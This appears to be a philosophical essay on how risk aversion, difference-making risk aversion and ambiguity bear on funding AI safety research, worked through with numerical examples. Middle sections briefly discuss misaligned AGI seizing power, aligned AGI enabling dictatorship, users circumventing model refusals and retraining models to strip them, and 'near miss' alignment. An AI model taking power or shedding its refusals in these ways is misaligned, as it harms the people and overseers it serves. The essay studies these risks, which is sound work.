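Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects to the second argument. Suppose two people can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or we can toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. If both square their probabilities, each values the toss at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, so both prefer the certain 5. Pettigrew's method adds up their welfare before adjusting for risk. The total is 11 with the toss, however the coin lands, and 10 without it, so the method recommends the toss.

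Pettigrew had already discussed a similar case and replied that any plausible theory that values total welfare will sometimes go against what everyone affected wants. Mogensen accepts this, but points out that such a theory can't then be defended as respecting people's attitudes to risk. One way to respect those attitudes would be to evaluate each option for each person using that person's own attitude to risk, then add up the results. But this method would favour the certain 5 in the example, which is sure to produce less total welfare, so a consequentialist who values total welfare can't accept the method.

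Future people create a further difficulty, because our choices affect who will exist. On Mogensen's view, a person has no level of welfare in a future where they never exist, so we can't calculate how good a gamble is for someone who may not be born. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) show that people's attitudes to risk may also depend on the choice. They imagine a parent who could have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child later, with a satisfactory life for certain. The first child would grow up risk-averse and the second risk-seeking, so whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk favours the other choice.

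They also explain the mountaineering case differently. The leader should turn back because she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This reason doesn't require her to adopt their attitude to risk. By contrast, we may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its cash value without asking how they feel about risk, because the ticket can't harm them.

None of this affects donors who are risk-averse on their own account. For them, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have a simpler reply, which is to work on making the future better. Suppose a donor in the first example could lower the chance of a terrible future from 40% to 30%. Shifting those ten percentage points to extinction would raise the REU from −28 to −15, while shifting them to the good future would raise it to −2. The second change stochastically dominates the first, so it is better whatever the donor's attitude to risk.

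Hastening extinction might not even reduce the chance of misery. Voluntary extinction would need everyone to cooperate, and the realistic alternatives include war, engineered diseases and reckless AI development. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that any of these could leave survivors in a worse world, and that advanced AI might take power from humanity without destroying it.

A defender of Pettigrew could answer that threats such as totalitarianism are hard to remove permanently, while extinction would remove them all. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also concede that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were the only options. Their reply therefore gives a risk-averse donor something better to fund, but it doesn't show that preventing extinction is good by the donor's own rule.

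They also find a puzzle in REU. Suppose the civilisations on two planets will either both become utopias (70%) or both become dystopias (30%), worth +100 or −100 per planet. With squared probabilities, this gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. If humanity dies out now, the gamble continues on the other planet and has an REU of −2. If humanity waits, it has a 50% chance of developing the means to prevent civilisation there too, and then dies out whether or not it succeeds. Waiting gives a chance to avoid the gamble on both planets, yet its REU is −15.5. As in the running example, adding probability to a middle outcome has taken more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. This counts against using REU to decide between extinction and survival at all.

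### Could successful alignment make misuse worse?

The kind of harm a backfire does now matters as well as its probability. Suppose the running example starts with no chance of a terrible future, and a backfire adds three percentage points to that chance instead of to the chance of extinction. With the research project, the overall chance of extinction is then 8.8%, and the chance of a terrible future is 0.6%. The project's expected value falls to 90, the same as doing nothing, and its REU is 80.9, compared with 81 for doing nothing and 81.7 for the alternative project. In this case, outcome risk aversion does count against a project for the way it might backfire, but only by a small margin.

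A project could also cause a terrible future by working as intended. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. Misaligned AGI, whose goals differ from those its designers intended, might take control of the world because power is useful for almost any goal. Aligned AGI would do what the people in charge of it wanted, and a small group could use it to dominate everyone else. People who can't control an AGI can't use it to build a lasting dictatorship, so alignment may reduce the risk of an AI takeover but increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

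Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this trade-off is inevitable. If developers aligned an AGI with the interests of everyone who matters morally, it wouldn't ignore anyone's interests. But they argue that many current techniques probably increase the risk of misuse. Training a model to be helpful and honest also makes it more useful to people with bad aims. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove them cheaply. The developers of constitutional AI, in which a model learns from another model's feedback based on written principles, acknowledged that the method could make harmful systems easier to train.

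The trade-off doesn't show that alignment is bad on balance. Misaligned AGI could also leave people alive but powerless, so failed alignment may lead to terrible futures as well as extinction. And a dictatorship is worse than extinction only if life under it would, on the whole, be worse than no life. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider both risks severe and don't claim that misuse is the worse of the two.

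Much depends on that comparison. Suppose a method lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 8% but creates some chance of permanent tyranny.

| Value of the tyranny | Highest acceptable chance, risk-neutral | Highest acceptable chance, REU with r(P) = P² |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1.00% | 0.95% |
| −1,000 | 0.18% | 0.17% |

Making the tyranny ten times worse cuts the acceptable chance by more than four-fifths, while switching from expected value to REU hardly changes it. So when a good future is likely, a funder's view of how bad the tyranny would be matters much more than their attitude to risk.

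### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

Some misuse of alignment methods is already happening. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that these methods will serve whatever values their user chooses. A developer can filter a model's training data to remove dangerous knowledge or historical facts. Later training can teach the model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or for criticism of a government. Hidden instructions and filters can control what the finished model tells its users.

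Much of Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes from China. The country's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are acceptable, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Censorship can also spread without the developer choosing it. Western models censor some answers in Simplified Chinese because they were trained on text that the Chinese government had already shaped. Ball and Hackemann also find private misuse, citing Elon Musk's public promises to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's model, Grok.

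These cases are better evidence of misuse than any argument about future AGI, but they are far from a future worse than extinction. They could lead to one only if control over information helped a cruel government stay in power more or less permanently. Governments censored newspapers and search engines long before they had language models, and they could crudely filter a model's answers without the latest research, so a single alignment paper may add little to their power. Ball and Hackemann think alignment research is needed to prevent serious harm, so they don't want it to stop. They recommend competition between models, audits of what developers have aligned them to, public education, and more thought by researchers about how others could use their work.

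### Could a nearly aligned system be worse than a misaligned one?

Some people who work on preventing extreme suffering worry about a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in giving a powerful AI system human values. A system with a goal unrelated to human life might kill everyone but would have no particular reason to fill the future with suffering. A nearly aligned system might aim to ensure that conscious beings exist but be wrong about what is good for them. For example, it might keep people alive at any cost, or an error in its training might reverse one of its goals so that it tried to cause the suffering it was meant to prevent.

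Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that partial alignment could be the "worst of both worlds" if it did little to prevent a takeover but made a system obedient enough for someone to misuse it catastrophically. They also describe the opposite case, in which partial alignment prevents a takeover but isn't enough to help anyone carry out a long and complicated plan for seizing power.

One objection to the near-miss argument is that few mistakes would produce extreme suffering. A slightly wrong set of values might lead to a dull or wasteful future, or one that people could still correct. A wholly misaligned system might also cause suffering, perhaps by creating conscious workers or running experiments on conscious beings. The argument holds only if near misses are more dangerous on average than complete failures, and nobody has observed either.

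Even if near misses are more dangerous, alignment research may still be worthwhile. Suppose that, in 100 cases where AI would otherwise have caused extinction, a new method makes 80 of the systems fully aligned and 20 nearly aligned. Two of the near misses lead to terrible futures, and the other 18 still end in extinction. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm unless a terrible future is at least 40 times as bad as a good future is good. Someone who gives overwhelming weight to extreme suffering may accept that ratio, but most people would probably want an argument for it.

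The effect of additional alignment research also depends on how much other people will do. A little more progress may turn complete failures into near misses if others will stop far short of success, or near misses into successes if they will nearly succeed without help. Worry about near misses can therefore be a reason either to avoid alignment research or to make sure someone finishes it.

### Which safety work would this kind of caution favour?

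A funder who is especially averse to terrible futures should prefer projects that make those futures less likely without increasing the chance of extinction. To limit misuse, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend good governance, models that are harder to manipulate, and AI control, meaning safeguards that don't rely on a system having the right goals. They also suggest research on giving AI systems limited goals, such as finishing a particular task, because such systems have less reason to seek power. To guard against near misses, the funder could fund tests for errors in a system's goals and ways to correct those errors after release.

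By the same reasoning, the funder should be more cautious about methods that only make a system obey its operator more reliably, especially if anyone can copy them. Such a method may still be worth funding if the operator is accountable to the public or if the alternative is a system that nobody can control.

How far this caution should go depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. Pettigrew found that his ranking held for any initial chance of extinction, but that at k = 1.5 it reversed if the long happy future was more than about 2.5 times as good as he had assumed. He didn't vary the chance of the long miserable future, which he set at 1 in 10 million, though it matters just as much. With his other figures unchanged, the Happy Future Fund comes first at k = 1.5 if that chance is below about 1 in 24 million. At k = 2, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 100 million.

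No evidence about the distant future could distinguish between probabilities this small. In the running example, risk aversion counted against preventing extinction only when more than about 45% of surviving futures were terrible. The two thresholds differ so much mainly because a good future was likely in the running example, while Pettigrew gave the long happy future a chance of 1 in 100,000. A funder who uses REU this way therefore needs to estimate the chance of a very good future as well as the chance of a terrible one.

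## What if we are averse to making things worse ourselves?

A funder with difference-making risk aversion may hesitate over a project that could backfire because they don't want to make things worse themselves. Unlike outcome risk aversion, this attitude counts the chance of a backfire directly against a project, and even a mild form can be enough to rule out the research project in the running example. But that project gives humanity the best chance of survival, so the funder has to decide whether their own part in a catastrophe matters more than how likely a catastrophe is.

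*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor choosing between two health charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. One charity is slightly better in expectation, but splitting the money cuts the chance of achieving nothing to perhaps 25%. Another donor chooses between a health charity and work to prevent human extinction, where the gift might have a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference. Many donors split the money in the first case or choose health in the second, and explain this as caution. That explanation works only if they are cautious about their own contribution, because caution about the state of the world gives no similar reason for either choice.

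In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, Clatterbuck describes one part of this attitude as an aversion to inefficacy. She imagines a philanthropist who thinks there is only a 1% chance that insects can feel anything, but who still moves millions of dollars from feeding malnourished children to improving insect farms. Because there are so many insects, the move could have the higher expected value, but it would almost certainly achieve nothing.

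Disliking futility and disliking harm can lead to opposite choices. In the running example, under the same assumptions, the research project has a 1.2% chance of averting a catastrophe and a 0.6% chance of causing one, while the alternative project has a 0.4% chance of averting one and never causes one. A funder who mainly feared achieving nothing would choose the research project because it is three times as likely to avert a catastrophe, and only a dislike of doing harm counts against that choice.

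### Three ways to count harm more heavily

The simplest rule multiplies the harm a project does by some number m before subtracting it from the benefit:

score = (chance of averting a catastrophe) − m × (chance of causing one).

The research project scores 0.012 − 0.006m, and the alternative project scores 0.004 whatever m is. When m is 1, the rule is risk-neutral and the research project scores highest. It scores below the alternative once m exceeds 4/3, and below doing nothing once m exceeds 2. A funder who minds causing a catastrophe 1.5 times as much as failing to prevent one would therefore choose the alternative project.

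Another approach applies Buchak's REU to the differences an act makes instead of to the final outcomes. If we count an averted catastrophe as +1 and a caused one as −1, the research project has a 99.4% chance of at least doing no harm and a 1.2% chance of also averting a catastrophe. With squared probabilities it is worth

−1 + 0.994² + 0.012² = −0.0118.

The alternative project ranks first at 0.004² = 0.000016, doing nothing ranks second at 0, and the research project ranks last. Squaring nearly doubles the weight of the 0.6% chance of harm, but shrinks the 1.2% chance of benefit to about 0.014%. A project with the same chance of harm would need about an 11% chance of averting a catastrophe to beat doing nothing. The total risk in the example is only 10%, so the rule would reject a project with this chance of harm even if it could remove all of the risk.

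A much weaker aversion to risk has a similar effect. With the risk function r(P) = Pᵏ, the research project ranks below the alternative once k exceeds about 1.06, and below doing nothing once k exceeds about 1.13. Pettigrew, who used the same function in an argument about extinction, described a k of just over 1.5 as moderate.

These figures also depend on what counts as a difference. If the funder counts the change in risk instead of the catastrophe itself, the research project's possible differences are −3, 0 and +2 percentage points, and its REU is −3 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.36 × 2 = −0.36 points. The alternative project's REU is 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 points. The ranking stays the same, but the alternative is worth 200 times as much as before. This matters when a funder compares safety work with a charity whose benefits are nearly certain, because the alternative project may be attractive to a funder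 who counts reductions in risk but will seem almost worthless to one who counts only averted catastrophes.

A different rule comes from Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, who defend *weighted linear utility* as an account of how people ought to choose. The theory itself is older, and Fishburn (1988) had already covered it in a book on preference and utility. It weights each outcome by how good or bad it is, not by where it ranks. If we let x₁ to xₙ be the differences an act might make, its value is

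[p₁w(x₁)x₁ + … + pₙw(xₙ)xₙ] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)],

where w(x) is the weight of a difference of size x and falls as x gets better. Dividing by the total weight makes the adjusted probabilities add up to 1 again, so the chooser is in effect calculating an expected value with more pessimistic probabilities. The next table gives "no difference" a weight of 1 and tries several weights for the other two outcomes.

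| Weight on averting a catastrophe | Weight on causing one | Research project | Alternative project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0060 | 0.0040 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.0042 | 0.0036 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.0024 | 0.0032 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.0030 | 0.0020 |

Because the project will probably make no difference, the total weight is always close to 1, and the rule behaves much like the multiplier. The research project ranks below the alternative once harm has about 4/3 the weight of benefit, and below doing nothing once harm has more than twice the weight.

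One of the two reasons Williamson and Bottomley give for preferring this theory to REU is that it lets people be more cautious when the stakes are high. Suppose a gamble has a 60% chance of doing some good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. For small amounts, the weights might be 0.95 for the good and 1.05 for the harm, and the chooser would accept. For very large amounts, they might be 0.2 and 1.8, and the chooser would refuse. Under REU, the chooser must make the same choice in both cases. A funder with such weights would be most cautious about catastrophic risks, where a successful project could also do the most good.

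Their other objection to REU is that it breaks a principle called *Betweenness*, which says that if you are indifferent between two options, you should also be indifferent to letting a coin choose between them. If REU squares probabilities, 25 units for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing are both worth 25, but tossing a coin to choose between them is worth only 18.75. A funder using REU could therefore rate two grants equally and still object to drawing lots between them. Weighted linear utility avoids this problem, but when we apply it to the difference a project makes, it can still reject the project that gives the best chance of survival.

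### Why do these rules prefer a lower chance of survival?

Every rule above can rank the research project last, even though the project gives the highest overall chance of survival. We can see how by sorting the possible histories into four groups. The catastrophe happens with or without the project in 8.8% of them, and in 89.4% it happens in neither case. The project averts a catastrophe in 1.2% and causes one in 0.6%.

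Without the project, the catastrophe therefore happens in 8.8% + 1.2% = 10% of histories. With the project, it happens in 8.8% + 0.6% = 9.4%. A difference-making rule gives the 0.6% extra weight because the funder caused those catastrophes. But they are no worse for the people in them than the 1.2% the project would have averted. If only survival and catastrophe matter, the research project stochastically dominates both other options.

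Greaves and colleagues illustrate the general point with a coin toss. The table gives the total value of the world after each option, where x is a small bonus.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | None |
| A | 20 | 10 | +10 either way |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 on heads, 20 + x on tails |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0 on heads, +20 on tails |

Options A and C are equally good for the world, since each gives an even chance of 10 or 20. B is at least as good as C however the coin lands, and better on tails, so B should also be better than A. Yet someone who is risk-averse about the difference they make will choose A if x is small enough, because A is sure to add 10 while B may add nothing. With squared probabilities, they choose A whenever x is below 20. If x were 19, they would choose an even chance of 10 or 20 over an even chance of 10 or 39.

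The same person will never choose an option that is certain to leave the world worse than another would. Their preferences can fail only the stronger test, which ignores whether the good result comes on heads or on tails. Greaves and colleagues argue that a purely benevolent person must pass this test too, since pure benevolence means preferring whichever option is better for the world. They conclude that difference-making risk aversion doesn't express benevolence. That alone doesn't make it wrong, because people can have other moral reasons. But many donors who think this way believe they are simply trying to do good, and if the argument is right, they are mistaken.

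### When many cautious funders act together

Several people with this attitude can together produce a result that they all consider worse than another they could have produced. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people who can each choose Safe or Risky. Safe saves two lives but does a small harm, equivalent to losing x lives. Risky saves either four lives or none, with equal probability, and if both people choose it, exactly one of them succeeds. If each person squares the probabilities, Risky is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 life and Safe is worth 2 − x, so both choose Safe as long as x is below 1. Together they save four lives and do harm equivalent to losing 2x lives. If both had chosen Risky, they would have saved four lives for certain and done no harm.

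The same thing could happen to two foundations that fund AI safety. Suppose there are two equally likely theories of how AI systems become dangerous, and exactly one is right. Research based on the right theory would lower the risk by three percentage points, and research based on the wrong one would raise it by one point. Each foundation could fund one of the two lines of research, or a safe project that lowers the risk by half a point. If they use REU on the change in risk, with squared probabilities, each research project is worth −1 + 0.25 × 4 = 0, so both choose the safe project and together lower the risk by one point. If each had funded a different line of research, one project would have backfired, but together they would have lowered the risk by two points for certain, assuming that the effects add up.

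Benevolent people can also fail to cooperate. Two friends who want to have lunch together may each guess wrongly which restaurant the other will choose. Greaves and colleagues reply that we can blame these failures on mistaken beliefs, poor communication or different views of the facts. In their example, the two people understand the situation perfectly and still choose badly because of what they want. They prove that if everyone shares the same beliefs and maximises the expectation of the same values, nobody would gain by departing alone from the best available combination of choices. They concede that people who care only about outcomes may also end up with a worse result if some of them are more risk-averse than others.

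The two foundations could solve their problem by caring about the difference they make together. A single foundation has the same problem with its own grants, since it may reject two projects separately but accept them as a pair. But it is hard to say why the group should be two foundations, or one year's grants, rather than all funders over all time. If the group includes everyone, its members again care about how the world turns out.

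### Can we defend the attitude?

One defence of focusing on our own effects is that we know more about them than about the world as a whole. A donor can estimate how many lives a health charity will save but not how much total value the world will contain, so it may be sensible to concentrate on what they can estimate. Similarly, people do a lot of good by looking after their own families, whose needs they understand best, even if everyone's welfare matters equally.

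However, this is a reason to pay attention to differences, not to give extra weight to harm. In the running example, a funder can calculate that the research project's expected reduction is 0.6 points without knowing whether the initial risk is 10% or 50%. Comparing expected reductions is enough to find the project that gives the best chance of survival.

A defender could apply the cautious rule only when it doesn't choose a dominated option. If a project's effect doesn't depend on how well the rest of the world is doing, and its worst result is better than a rival's, the rival can't dominate it. Safety projects fail this condition because their effects depend heavily on what would have happened anyway: a project can avert a catastrophe only if one was coming, and can cause one only if one wasn't. Even when the condition holds for every particular state of the world, a rival may still dominate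 once we account for uncertainty about which state is actual. Christian Tarsney argued in 2020 that if we are uncertain enough about the value of everything we don't affect, the option with the higher expected value will almost always dominate.

Another defence is that actually causing something good or bad matters in itself. Most people blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely, even if both took the same risk. They may also admire someone who saved lives more than someone who only had a good chance of saving them. If causing outcomes does matter in this way, it could be reasonable to want to be sure of having done good.

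Greaves and colleagues show how this desire can go wrong. In one case, two passers-by see a child drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would be the better rescuer, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to do good herself. In another case, Jon hopes that a landslide is severe rather than mild, because he could then save six people instead of two, even though 14 people would die instead of one. A defender can avoid Jacinta's mistake by saying that it matters that someone makes a difference, no matter who, but would still have to explain why we shouldn't hope for disasters that give rescuers more to do.

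For AI safety, the argument from causation has a further gap. If causing good and causing harm matter equally, the research project is still the better choice, because it is twice as likely to avert a catastrophe as to cause one. The funder would need a separate reason to give more weight to causing harm than to causing an equal good. They would also probably never know what they had caused. If the project backfired and a catastrophe followed, there would be only a 3 in 13 chance that the backfire caused it, because 10 of the 13 points of risk were there already.

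A third defence is that improvement is valuable in itself. Many people think a life that starts badly and gets better is preferable to one that starts well and gets worse, even if both contain the same total happiness. They might likewise care whether the world is improving as well as how good it is. But improvement is change over time, while difference-making rules compare an act's outcome with what would have happened otherwise. Averting a catastrophe, for example, makes a large difference but may leave the world no better than it was last year.

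Greaves and colleagues suspect that many donors really want their own lives to be meaningful. A donor who saves hundreds of children has clearly achieved something, while one who spends a fortune on preventing an extinction that was never going to happen may feel that the sacrifice was wasted. They find this motive understandable but unstable, because if benevolence is what gives the donor's life meaning, it can hardly gain more meaning from a choice the donor knows to be worse for others. This reply works less well against a donor who seeks meaning elsewhere, such as in personal achievement, but that donor can't claim to be choosing what does the most good.

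### Does the rule lead to doing nothing?

Even people who accept some form of the attitude have objected to comparing every act with a fixed default of doing nothing. If only consequences matter, it is unclear why doing nothing deserves special treatment. It is also sometimes unclear what counts as doing nothing. A foundation that does nothing may keep its money for next year, or leave another foundation to pay for the same project. Greaves and colleagues accept the default only for the sake of argument.

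Using a default also makes almost any act look dangerous, because small acts can have large and unpredictable effects. Suppose a coin will be tossed, and there will be a tornado on heads if we do nothing and on tails if we act. The chance of a tornado is one half either way. But compared with doing nothing, acting has an even chance of preventing a tornado and of causing one. If a tornado reduces value by one unit, acting has an REU of −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5 with squared probabilities. We should then do nothing, even if acting also brought a benefit of 0.4 units.

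This affects even the alternative project, which we have assumed can never do harm. But a real grant would move people between jobs, change what other funders do and influence which ideas become popular. When the differences are measured in catastrophes, the alternative project's REU is only 0.000016. A side effect with about a 1 in 125,000 chance of causing a catastrophe would make that score negative. Nobody could rule out such a small chance for any grant that might influence AI development, so the funder would do nothing.

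Caution leads to inaction less quickly under the multiplier than under REU. With m at 2, the alternative project would still beat doing nothing unless its side effects had at least a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe, assuming they were equally likely to avert one. Under REU, caution leads to inaction especially quickly when large benefits are unlikely.

The default can also be a plan that is already under way. Suppose the funder has been paying for the research project and is considering whether to stop. Stopping has a 1.2% chance of leading to a catastrophe that the project would have averted, and a 0.6% chance of avoiding one it would have caused. Its REU is

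−1 + 0.988² + 0.006² = −0.0238,

so the funder should continue. A funder who compares the same project with doing nothing should refuse to start it. Their choice depends on whether a grant renews automatically, which has nothing to do with the project's effect on the world.

The result is similar when the funder could influence someone else. If another foundation is about to support the research project, persuading it not to has the same two possible effects as stopping the project. A funder who refuses to pay for the project because it is too dangerous should therefore also refuse to argue against it.

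### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to score the project with doing nothing as the default, score doing nothing with the project as the default, and subtract the second score from the first. The research project gets −0.0118 − (−0.0238) = 0.0120 and the alternative project gets 0.000016 − (−0.0080) = 0.0080, so the research project ranks first.

These scores are exactly twice the expected values of 0.006 and 0.004. This always happens with squared probabilities, so the repair removes the funder's caution along with the bias towards inaction. Other risk functions may preserve some sensitivity to risk. But if catastrophes averted and caused are the only differences that count, any strictly increasing risk function will rank a project above doing nothing if the project is more likely to avert a catastrophe than to cause one. The funder therefore can no longer give harm extra weight in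 that comparison.

We could also give less than proportional weight to large differences in both directions, for example by using an S-shaped utility function such as the arctangent. In the tornado case, the research project then scores 0.41 and the alternative 0.37, which is nearly even, when we measure differences in points of risk. But this rule also plays down very large harms. If a backfire raised the risk by 30 points instead of 3, the research project would raise the risk by 4.8 points on average, and the rule would still rank it above doing nothing, which few people who worry about backfires would accept.

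A more radical solution is to change which outcomes we compare. We list each option's outcomes from worst to best and compare the worst with the worst, the next with the next, and so on, instead of comparing what would happen in the same state of the world. In the worst 9.4% of cases, both the research project and doing nothing lead to catastrophe. In the next 0.6%, the project leads to survival and doing nothing leads to catastrophe. In the rest, both lead to survival. The project therefore counts as having a 0.6% chance of doing good and no chance of doing harm. Its REU is 0.006² = 0.000036, compared with 0.000016 for the alternative.

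This method never chooses a stochastically dominated option, and it treats the two tornado options as equally good. But it loses much of what made difference-making attractive. A catastrophe that the project causes in one history cancels one that it averts in another, so the method does not separately count the harm the funder causes. The choice can also depend on the welfare of people whom neither option affects, because their welfare helps determine which outcomes match. We could leave those people out, but the method might then choose dominated options.

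The remaining repairs change the default. If the default is the option with the highest expected value, every other option makes a zero or negative difference on average. A risk-averse funder will never prefer one of them to the default, so the rule gives the same answer as maximizing expected value. If the default is the option with the lowest expected value, nothing changes in the running example, because that option is doing nothing, which was already the default.

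A random choice among the available options might be a more neutral default, because someone who knew nothing about the options would choose that way. But the ranking of two grants could then change when a third application arrived, even if nobody wanted to fund the third. The ranking would also depend on how we count options, such as whether two versions of the same proposal count as one or two. Imagining complete ignorance may also seem artificial, because a real funder nearly always knows which option amounts to doing nothing.

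We could also use every option as the default in turn and combine the results. This can make the rule less cautious than risk neutrality. Suppose we can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. If the gamble is the default, choosing the certain life has a tiny chance of losing nearly a million lives, and a concave utility function may magnify that loss until the gamble looks better. We could instead avoid a default by comparing options only in pairs, but Greaves and colleagues note that risk aversion would then lead to cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

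### Is this the same as a duty not to do harm?

Many people believe that killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and a funder might defend a multiplier above 1 on that basis, since both ideas treat a person's own acts as special. Greaves and colleagues, citing the philosopher Liam Murphy, note that a moral constraint may forbid me to kill an innocent person even if doing so would prevent several other killings. Under a principle of beneficence, by contrast, I should stand aside if someone else would do more good.

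Bernard Williams gave a famous example in which a traveller called Jim can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them. Many philosophers think he should shoot but has a powerful reason not to, because he would be killing someone. Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion is harder to defend in this way. Donors who are trying to do as much good as possible usually mean their caution to be benevolent, whereas Jim's reluctance isn't meant that way.

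A constraint against harm is also narrower than a difference-making rule. It normally concerns acts such as killing, deceiving or recklessly endangering someone, and doesn't prohibit opening a window, even if that changes the weather. It gives no reason to avoid projects that may fail without causing harm, or to prefer a likely small benefit to an unlikely large one. A funder could accept the constraint and still be risk-neutral about everything it permits.

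Whether the constraint applies to the research project depends on how the project might do harm. If the researchers planned to release a system they knew might kill people, the case would resemble reckless endangerment. If they publish a method that other companies later use carelessly, those companies share the responsibility, although the researchers may still have a duty to foresee the misuse. A multiplier can't represent this distinction, because it gives both projects the same score if the probabilities are the same.

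It also matters who bears the risk. Many doctors would hesitate to give a vaccine that prevented two deaths for every one it caused, partly because some patients would die while others benefited. If the loss is human extinction, however, everyone lives or dies together, and the research project raises each person's chance of survival from 90% to 90.6%. The victims of a backfire could still complain that they would have lived if the funder had done nothing. But before anyone knows how the project will turn out, each person has more reason to want it than to forbid it, if the estimated chances are right.

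## What if the chance of backfire is unknown?

In the running example, the research project has a 20% chance of backfiring. A funder could defend that figure if researchers had tried 100 similar projects and 20 of them had raised the risk. AI safety research has no such record, so a real funder may find 5% and 35% equally reasonable and have no good reason to choose a number in between. Decision theorists call this *ambiguity*. A funder who dislikes ambiguity may reject a project that they would support if they knew the chance of backfire was 20%.

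Greaves and colleagues illustrate the attitude with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person chooses an urn, draws a ball and wins $100 if it is the winning colour. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this. If they prefer the first urn when red wins, they must think the chance of red in the second is below one half. If they also prefer it when black wins, they must think the same about black. Both can't be true, because the two chances have to add up to one.

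When the chance of backfire is unknown, we can use a set of probabilities containing every estimate the evidence allows, instead of a single probability. Each estimate gives its own expected value. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Lara Buchak returns to her example of a trip to the beach and supposes that the weather forecasters disagree. The trip is worth 4.7 on the most optimistic forecast and 3.3 on the most pessimistic. Similarly, suppose the research project's chance of success is still 60%, but its chance of backfire could be anything from 5% to 35%. Its expected reduction in risk then ranges from 1.05 points if the chance of backfire is 5% to 0.15 points if it is 35%. If the alternative project's figures are reliable, its expected reduction is still 0.4 points.

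### Maximin and the mixed rule

The most cautious way to use a set of probabilities is *maximin over expected values*. The chooser scores each option by the lowest expected value it has under any probability in the set, and picks the option with the highest score. Here the research project scores 0.15 and the alternative 0.4, so the funder chooses the alternative.

A less extreme rule, *α-maximin*, also takes account of the most favourable estimate:

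score = α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value).

When α is 1, this rule is the same as maximin. A chooser is ambiguity-averse if α is above 0.5, neutral if it is 0.5, and ambiguity-seeking if it is lower. Greaves and colleagues put α on the least favourable estimate, as here, while Buchak puts it on the most favourable, so her cautious chooser has a low α. With the range from 5% to 35%, the research project scores 1.05 − 0.9α and beats the alternative if α is below about 0.72. A moderately ambiguity-averse funder would therefore still support it.

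The funder may know much less than this. Suppose that one group of experts predicts that the research project will lower the risk by 2 points, another predicts no effect, and a third predicts that it will raise the risk by 3 points. The experts also disagree about whether the alternative project will lower the risk by 0.5 points or do nothing. If the funder has no idea how likely each group is to be right, the three possible effects in the original example become rival estimates. The research project then scores

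(1 − α) × 2 − α × 3 = 2 − 5α,

and the alternative scores 0.5(1 − α). The research project beats the alternative only if α is below 1/3, and beats doing nothing only if α is below 0.4.

| α | Research project, backfire 5% to 35% | Alternative, known effect | Research project, rival estimates | Alternative, rival estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
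| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.40 | −1.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | −3.00 | 0 |

With rival estimates, even a funder who is neutral about ambiguity rejects the research project. This funder considers only the best and worst estimates and gives them equal weight, so a harm of 3 points outweighs a benefit of 2. In the original example, success was three times as likely as backfire, which more than made up for the larger harm, but the funder no longer uses those probabilities.

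### Counting a missed benefit as a loss

*Minimax regret* is another way to choose without probabilities. An option's regret in a given scenario is the gap between what it achieves and what the best available option would have achieved. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The next table applies it to the rival estimates.

| Effect of the research project | Effect of the alternative | Regret: research project | Regret: alternative | Regret: doing nothing |
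|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the risk by 2 | Lowers it by 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Lowers the risk by 2 | None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| None | Lowers it by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| None | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises the risk by 3 | Lowers it by 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Raises the risk by 3 | None | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The worst regret is 3.5 points for the research project and 2 points each for the alternative and doing nothing. The rule therefore rejects the research project and ranks the other two equally. But the alternative is never worse than doing nothing, so it seems the sensible choice.

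Doing nothing has a large regret because the funder might have missed the chance to lower the risk by 2 points. Maximin ignores missed benefits, but minimax regret counts them the same as harm, so it doesn't automatically favour inaction. If a backfire raised the risk by only 1 point, the research project's worst regret would fall to 1.5 and minimax regret would choose it, whereas maximin would still reject it because it might do some harm. The two rules also disagree when the chance of backfire is between 5% and 35%. Minimax regret then chooses the research project, which has a worst regret of 0.25 points compared with the alternative's 0.65, while maximin still rejects it.

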